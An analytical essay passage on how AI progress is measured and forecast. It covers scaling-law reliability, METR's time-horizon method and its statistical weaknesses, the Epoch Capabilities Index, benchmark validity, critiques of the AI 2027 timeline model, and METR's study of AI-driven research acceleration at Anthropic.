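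In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, performance improved irregularly, stayed flat or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could completely alter the pattern.

Some of the same researchers then tried to do without a formula. The usual method is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve that relates average loss to accuracy on each task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, which uses a model's scores during the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens to predict scores for the rest of the run. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves, even though the curves were given the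 model's true future loss. The curves' error was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families as on familiar ones.

Average loss seems to discard useful information, since two models with the same average can predict different tokens poorly. But much of the improvement comes from the early scores of the model being forecast, which the network could use and the logistic curves could not. A version of the network that saw only those scores, with no information about loss, still beat the curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list. Forecasting a run already under way is also less ambitious than forecasting a model nobody has started to train. And, like Centaur, the network predicts without offering an explanation that anyone could test separately.

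### What would earn the word "law"

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power law as computing power increases, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable but uninteresting by itself. They find the strong one interesting, but think it cannot be falsified because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when.

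Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism of the strong hypothesis is fair as long as unpredictability is part of the definition of emergence. A researcher who names a task, a score and a model size in advance, as OpenAI did for its programming problems, makes a falsifiable claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that current tests can show how such a score relates to cognitive ability.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. They say that a loss that stopped falling would refute it, but a formula with a floor implies that the loss will eventually level off. They also give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the size of the exponent, which would exclude Kaplan's 0.050 for computing power, but few researchers would regard that as a refutation, since the exponent depends on whether the formula has a floor. More flexible formulas make the hypothesis even harder to refute. In *Unified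 Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose one that can bend several times and even turn upwards, with many constants to fit. Because a good fit would therefore mean little, every graph in their paper includes points that they kept out of the fitting, and they report that the formula extrapolates considerably better than simpler ones. The hypothesis becomes easy to refute if researchers fix the formula and its constants before training the larger model.

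The weak hypothesis is still interesting. It led companies to build models that were too large for their data, and they used a better version of it to get more from the same budget.

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, is probably the closest match. Every spring has its own stiffness, which engineers have to measure, and the law fails if the force is too great. Similarly, researchers have to fit a scaling law again for each kind of network, text and training method. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the laws do not always carry over between network designs. For example, the performance of some image models levels off at both very low and very high computing power.

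By this modest standard, the formulas for loss count as laws, at least within one training method, but most formulas for task scores do not. Physicists can also explain a spring's stiffness by the forces between its atoms, and engineers know from tests roughly how far they can stretch it. Cagnetta's derivation might eventually provide a similar explanation for scaling laws. To learn how far a scaling law holds, companies still have to train the larger model and see whether its loss stays on the curve.

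## Whether AI capability is a quantity that can be measured

Researchers can measure a language model's test loss precisely, but the loss does not show which jobs the model can do. Forecasters and AI companies therefore also follow scores that should reflect capability more directly. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's chart shows exponential growth, while Epoch's is closer to a straight line, although both use the same kind of data.

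Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability, which a ranking of models does not provide. Gains on the tests must also carry over to ordinary work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

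Each AI system then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success, p, depends on the task's length, t, through a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a system succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a 15-minute task, five of ten at a one-hour task and two of ten at a four-hour task. A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a smaller β, the two horizons would be further apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

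The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them much faster. The system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length clearly affects how hard a task is for GPT-5.

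### From 50 minutes to 12 hours

METR published its first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but followed a similar trend. Models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

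In early 2026 METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

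The table shows horizons on this suite with their 95 per cent intervals. The last column divides the upper limit by the estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
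| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains the jump in the last row. To locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its results gave little indication of where its limit was. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

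The choice of curve also matters more near the end of the suite. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 60 per cent of four-hour tasks, the longest available. The logistic curve through these two points falls to 50 per cent at about 7.5 hours. If only its score on the short tasks then improves, to 99 per cent, the curve gets steeper and the horizon drops to 5.2 hours. METR (2026) found the same effect in real data. When METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

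Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public, about 15 per cent of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's analyst suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Noisy measurements can still be informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally but still concluded from it that the forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5, though nobody could say by how much.

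METR has since built a harder suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

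### Why the trend is firmer than the level

METR's calculation treats the length of each task as exactly known, but people's times vary widely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 per cent. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

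An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Suppose three models come out four months apart, with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If typical programmers take 2.3 times as long as the people METR timed, the horizons should be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, but they still double every four months. The error also has only a modest effect on dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

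An error that grows with the length of the task changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose METR overstates task lengths by a further 10 per cent with every doubling. A measured doubling is then a real increase by a factor of only 2/1.1, or 1.82, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be about 152 days.

Such an error is possible because METR estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks without timing anyone. One of the first paper's main authors, writing for METR, thinks the error would hardly affect the long-run trend, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000. But he passes on a colleague's warning that it could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, which can't be checked without data that METR has not released. If METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, the recorded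 times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

The 10 per cent figure also covers only changes in how one treats human times. When METR changed the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20 per cent. And a firm past trend does not determine what comes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) presents four models that fit the data from version 1.1 equally well but give very different forecasts.

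### One number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests than METR's suite, but most models have taken only some of them. Epoch fills the gaps with a latent-trait model, which assumes that a single unobserved property lies behind all the scores. Psychologists make the same assumption when they calculate a general intelligence score from several tests. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

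score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is Rasch's formula with the slope α added. A computer searches for the values of θ, δ and α that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, model A scores 50 per cent and model B scores 88, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 50, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore three units above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, and Epoch chose them so that GPT-5 scores 150.

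Models that do well on one benchmark broadly do well on others, as the method requires, so the index gives a reasonable overall ranking. But a single number cannot show large differences between kinds of work, such as when a model has improved at coding and not at anything else.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

In the example, the step from A to B is twice as large as the step from B to C. But one can rewrite the formula with a new capability score K = e^θ and a new difficulty score L = e^δ. With α still at 1, it becomes

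score = K/(K + L)

The new scale predicts exactly the same benchmark results as the old one. If A's capability was 0 on the old scale, A, B and C now have capabilities of 1, 7.4 and 20.1, and the step from A to B is about half as large as the step from B to C. Benchmark results therefore can't show which scale is right, and Fechner's steps of sensation had the same problem.

METR's formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty. A horizon in hours therefore works like K, and Epoch's index works like θ, so METR's chart can show exponential growth while Epoch's is nearly straight, even if both track the same progress.

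Published figures support this. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. By the five-point rule, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly the rate in version 1.1. Some agreement is expected, because the rule came from models in METR's own sample.

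Whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially depends on which quantity "capability" refers to. If capability is proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added more than six hours in under three months, was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. If it is proportional to the logarithm of the hours, the step was 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

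Defenders of the time horizon can reply that an hour of work, unlike a point on an index, means something outside the model. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and "succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours" is a definite claim. This is a good reason to prefer hours for questions about labour. But METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A system that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

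Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian found that this is roughly true for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of leading models passed through this range between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of their rapid growth during those two years may reflect the tasks rather than the models.

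Epoch's index has a similar weakness. Unlike the questions in Rasch's model, Epoch's benchmarks differ in α, so one unit of capability changes the odds of a correct answer by different factors on different benchmarks. The mix of benchmarks also changes. Progress on the index seemed to speed up in 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But researchers were also adding many new tests of maths and coding then, and those subjects suit such models. The apparent speed-up could come from better models, tests that favour them, or both.

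These objections mostly don't affect rankings, but a different scale that fits the data just as well could reverse a comparison such as "capability grew twice as much this year as last".

### What the tasks leave out

A scale with even intervals might still measure the wrong thing. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 experts, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They found that many benchmarks relied on vague or disputed definitions of the ability being tested, and that only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark for mathematical reasoning, for example, may consist of word problems that also test reading. A low score could then come from weak reasoning or weak reading, and a high score could come from having seen similar problems in training.

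Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's benchmark has so many faults that it is hard to say what it shows. He argues first that the tasks are unrealistic, relying largely on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer has to be able to mark every solution, which leaves little room for value judgements. The tasks involve no other people or AI systems and rarely require economical use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles. METR says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience.

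A biased sample mainly affects the level of the horizons. If the people METR timed are unusually fast, each task looks shorter than it would for an average programmer, but this cannot produce a steady rise from one model to the next. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem because they can affect the trend too. AI companies train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, so models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that needs a person to judge it. METR's author concedes this and writes that avoiding it would require METR to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

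METR has compared its results with those for other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, but the trends in the other areas were also exponential, which METR's supporters take as confirmation. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin objects that the other benchmarks share the same sources of error. He says that people often guessed the task lengths, that the tasks are just as artificial, and that companies train their models for all of them. If he is right, the agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests.

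In one study outside METR, task length did not predict difficulty for models. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between their success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes. METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

In its November update, METR tried to cover some of what the earlier tasks left out. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter for whether AI could take over AI research, which involves deciding what is worth doing as well as doing it. The results suggest that a single horizon would overstate what models can do in such work, though two exercises are too few to show how large the gap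 is or whether it is closing.

### Work inside AI companies

The best check on a benchmark is performance on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

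The kind of work affected success at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, including 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

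Naam compared these data, and a similar chart Google DeepMind published for its own staff, with what one would expect from benchmarks. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates of this 80 per cent horizon from Epoch's index are roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

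Part of the gap arises because METR timed professionals who were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code. Naam reports estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR lists as five hours long might take the specialist 30 minutes. Dividing METR's times by ten would reduce the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. Vague requests and dependence on other people's work could plausibly account for much of what remains, since METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks. METR also found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

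Neither side of Naam's comparison is a direct measurement. The benchmark figures come from extending the five-point rule beyond four hours, the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces. For the other side, OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people without timing anyone doing them.

The claim that the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so company work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years at METR's rate of 131 days. If the trend is slower in real work, the delay keeps getting longer. The success rates in OpenAI's summary allow a rough check. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fitting METR's curve gives these horizons:

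| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says. Both can be true because the curve flattened, with agents improving more on long tasks than the old curve implied. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

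The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI found large differences between kinds of work, and the Russian report notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the agents' progress. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new agents the same sample of its researchers' tasks. If METR's contractors also did those tasks and were timed, the results would show how much of the factor of 33 comes from the choice of people and how much from the work.

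## Whether AI timeline models add evidence to their assumptions

METR's time horizons describe what AI systems have already done. To predict a date from them, a forecaster has to choose a curve, extend it, and decide how long a horizon AI would need for the job in question. The best-known attempt is part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and soon runs the whole economy. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group also published five research appendices and the code for a model of when AI will be able to do the programming in AI research.

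### From a trend to a spread of dates

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, 80 times as long as the month and a half Nikola Jurkovic chose.

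A program calculates when the horizon will reach that length and adds a few months for the system to become cheap enough. It then shortens the whole wait, because AI should speed up research before it can do all of that research. Most inputs are guesses with a range. The doubling time, for example, has an 80 per cent chance of being between 2.5 and 9 months. The program draws a value from each range, works out a date, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the resulting spread of dates.

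Running the model thousands of times shows what the forecasters' guesses imply together, but it adds no facts about AI. The model gave a median date of 2027 or 2028 with its authors' parameters and 2032 with those from another group, FutureSearch.

The authors preferred the second version. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then extends the time horizon as before, but only to tasks that take about half a month. It then adds time for several gaps between benchmark tasks and real work, such as the greater complexity of real software projects. On the central estimates, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the other steps take 24.5 months. The forecasters estimated the gaps directly, and nobody can check those estimates because they concern systems that don't exist yet.

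### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to a constant doubling time. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.86. The time needed for n doublings is

t = 6 + 6·0.9 + 6·0.9² + … = 60·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

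As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, and the horizon is then infinite. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so the date is the same whether AI can initially do hour-long or one-second tasks. In general, the model breaks down after T₀/α, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction. For AI 2027's central values, that is 45 months.

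A computational physicist who writes as titotal derived the formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, working from the forecast's verbal description of the curve. titotal had looked more closely at the curve because a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. On the central superexponential curve alone, before any speed-up from AI research, the shorter starting horizon delays Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

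As titotal accepts, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while. Its users can exclude the impossible part from what it is meant to describe, as with the first seconds of the forgetting curve. But AI 2027's forecast uses the part of the curve close to the breakdown. The curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold about 37 months into the 45 before it breaks down, when the horizon is doubling every 25 days.

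Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo argue that each further increase in task length demands fewer new skills. To them, going from 100-year projects to 1,000-year projects seems much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. Neither argument yields the 10 per cent figure. The authors concede that their choice of function is fairly arbitrary, and the original model included no uncertainty about the 10 per cent.

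### One past and several futures

The table shows three curves that all pass through a horizon of 15 minutes today. The first doubles every seven months. The second is the superexponential curve, with its first doubling from now taking six months. The third is S-shaped (logistic), with a ceiling of ten hours.

| Months from today | Constant doubling | Shrinking doublings | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
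| −24 | 1.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| −12 | 4.6 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 7.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 48 | 29 hours | 9,900 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 95 hours | infinite | 9.1 hours |

METR's estimates for single models are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, so two years of data could not distinguish these curves. Four years later, the curves differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

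titotal found the same problem in METR's actual data, which then had 11 points. A superexponential curve and another accelerating curve, each with three free parameters, fitted almost equally well. The first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

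| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20 per cent shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at the rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

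The top two curves have since failed. They required 80% horizons of a month and a half by the middle of 2026, but measured horizons were then a few hours at most. The second curve used Jurkovic's central values, so its failure is evidence against those values. It is much weaker evidence against the model as a whole, which spread its probability over many curves and years.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumes that AI already speeds up research and that this effect grows smoothly, so it also implies how fast research went in the past. By titotal's calculation, progress in 2025 should have been about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3 to 30 per cent. The authors could have run this check before publishing, without waiting for any new data.

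The RE-Bench step had a different fault. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and set its ceiling themselves, at a third above their estimate of the best human score. Early data give little indication of where such a curve will level off. When titotal had the fitting program estimate the ceiling, the result was barely above the scores AI had already reached. The authors' fit implied that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

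### A "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated as AI 2027's prediction did not represent typical runs of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They also agreed to make clear both that the "exponential" case speeds up too once AI helps with research and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

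The forecasters maintained that their forecast had some value. They argued that nobody has data on how AI will speed up its own development, and that a model that leaves this effect out also makes an assumption about it. They called their model the "least bad" available and said they published it so that readers could see where the dates came from and other people could improve on it. A revised version gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still put the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 per cent.

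The best available model can still be a poor guide, and Lifland accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. The authors had also formed their views and nearly finished the scenario before METR published its trend. Even so, the modelling changed some of their minds. Kokotajlo moved his date for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028, in significant part because of it. People can learn from a calculation that their beliefs are inconsistent, which is a good reason to revise them even without new data.

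### Later, earlier, much earlier

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from the new assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The forecasts still depended heavily on single guesses. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that changing one parameter can move a milestone from 2028 to 2050. The simple curve is also sensitive to one assumption. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years after about 37 months if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, 73 months if the doubling time is constant, and 168 months if each doubling is 10 per cent longer.

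AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved forecasts earlier for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the forecasts changed mainly because of new measurements. METR had released its new task suite, recent models had kept to the fast trend, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

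Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder about six months earlier.

The forecasts shifted slightly again in the summer, then most sharply in November. The blogger Zvi quotes the new ones in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research as a whole, moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher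 in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The forecasters said the biggest influence was a study of Anthropic that METR had published a few days earlier.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment. The part of their analysis that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

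Drawing on the other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is sensibly wider than the 95 per cent interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks.

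The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different route. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Someone who fits a steeper line through such a jump mistakes it for a faster trend. The unreleased models are some evidence against this reading. After a one-off jump, one would expect later models to return to the old slope, but in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

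The figure of 1.9 also depends on the index's scale. If an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, the second rise is 1.9 times the first, but only about 1.7 times if both are measured in logarithms. Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and reported in August that it was below that threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. An estimate this uncertain cannot show whether the company was above or below 2. Anthropic has since declared in its stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

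METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The company's computing power did not grow faster than before, and the change began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not show up in the finished models, perhaps because staff had to wait for experiments to run.

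The rest of the case for the 80 per cent is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them as commercially necessary and says the details would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

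That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders with a judgement rather than an argument they can examine. Ord disputes the benchmark trend, but the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the rest for mistakes the way titotal checked AI 2027's code. Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the dispute, since METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

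METR's independence still gives its study some weight. It was willing to contradict Anthropic, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". But the AI Futures Project made the study its main reason for earlier dates, so its forecast depends on evidence that its readers cannot see.

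### Keeping score

A probability forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The logarithmic score, which Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

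In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the AI specialists 8.6 per cent. AI reached the standard in July 2025, so their forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

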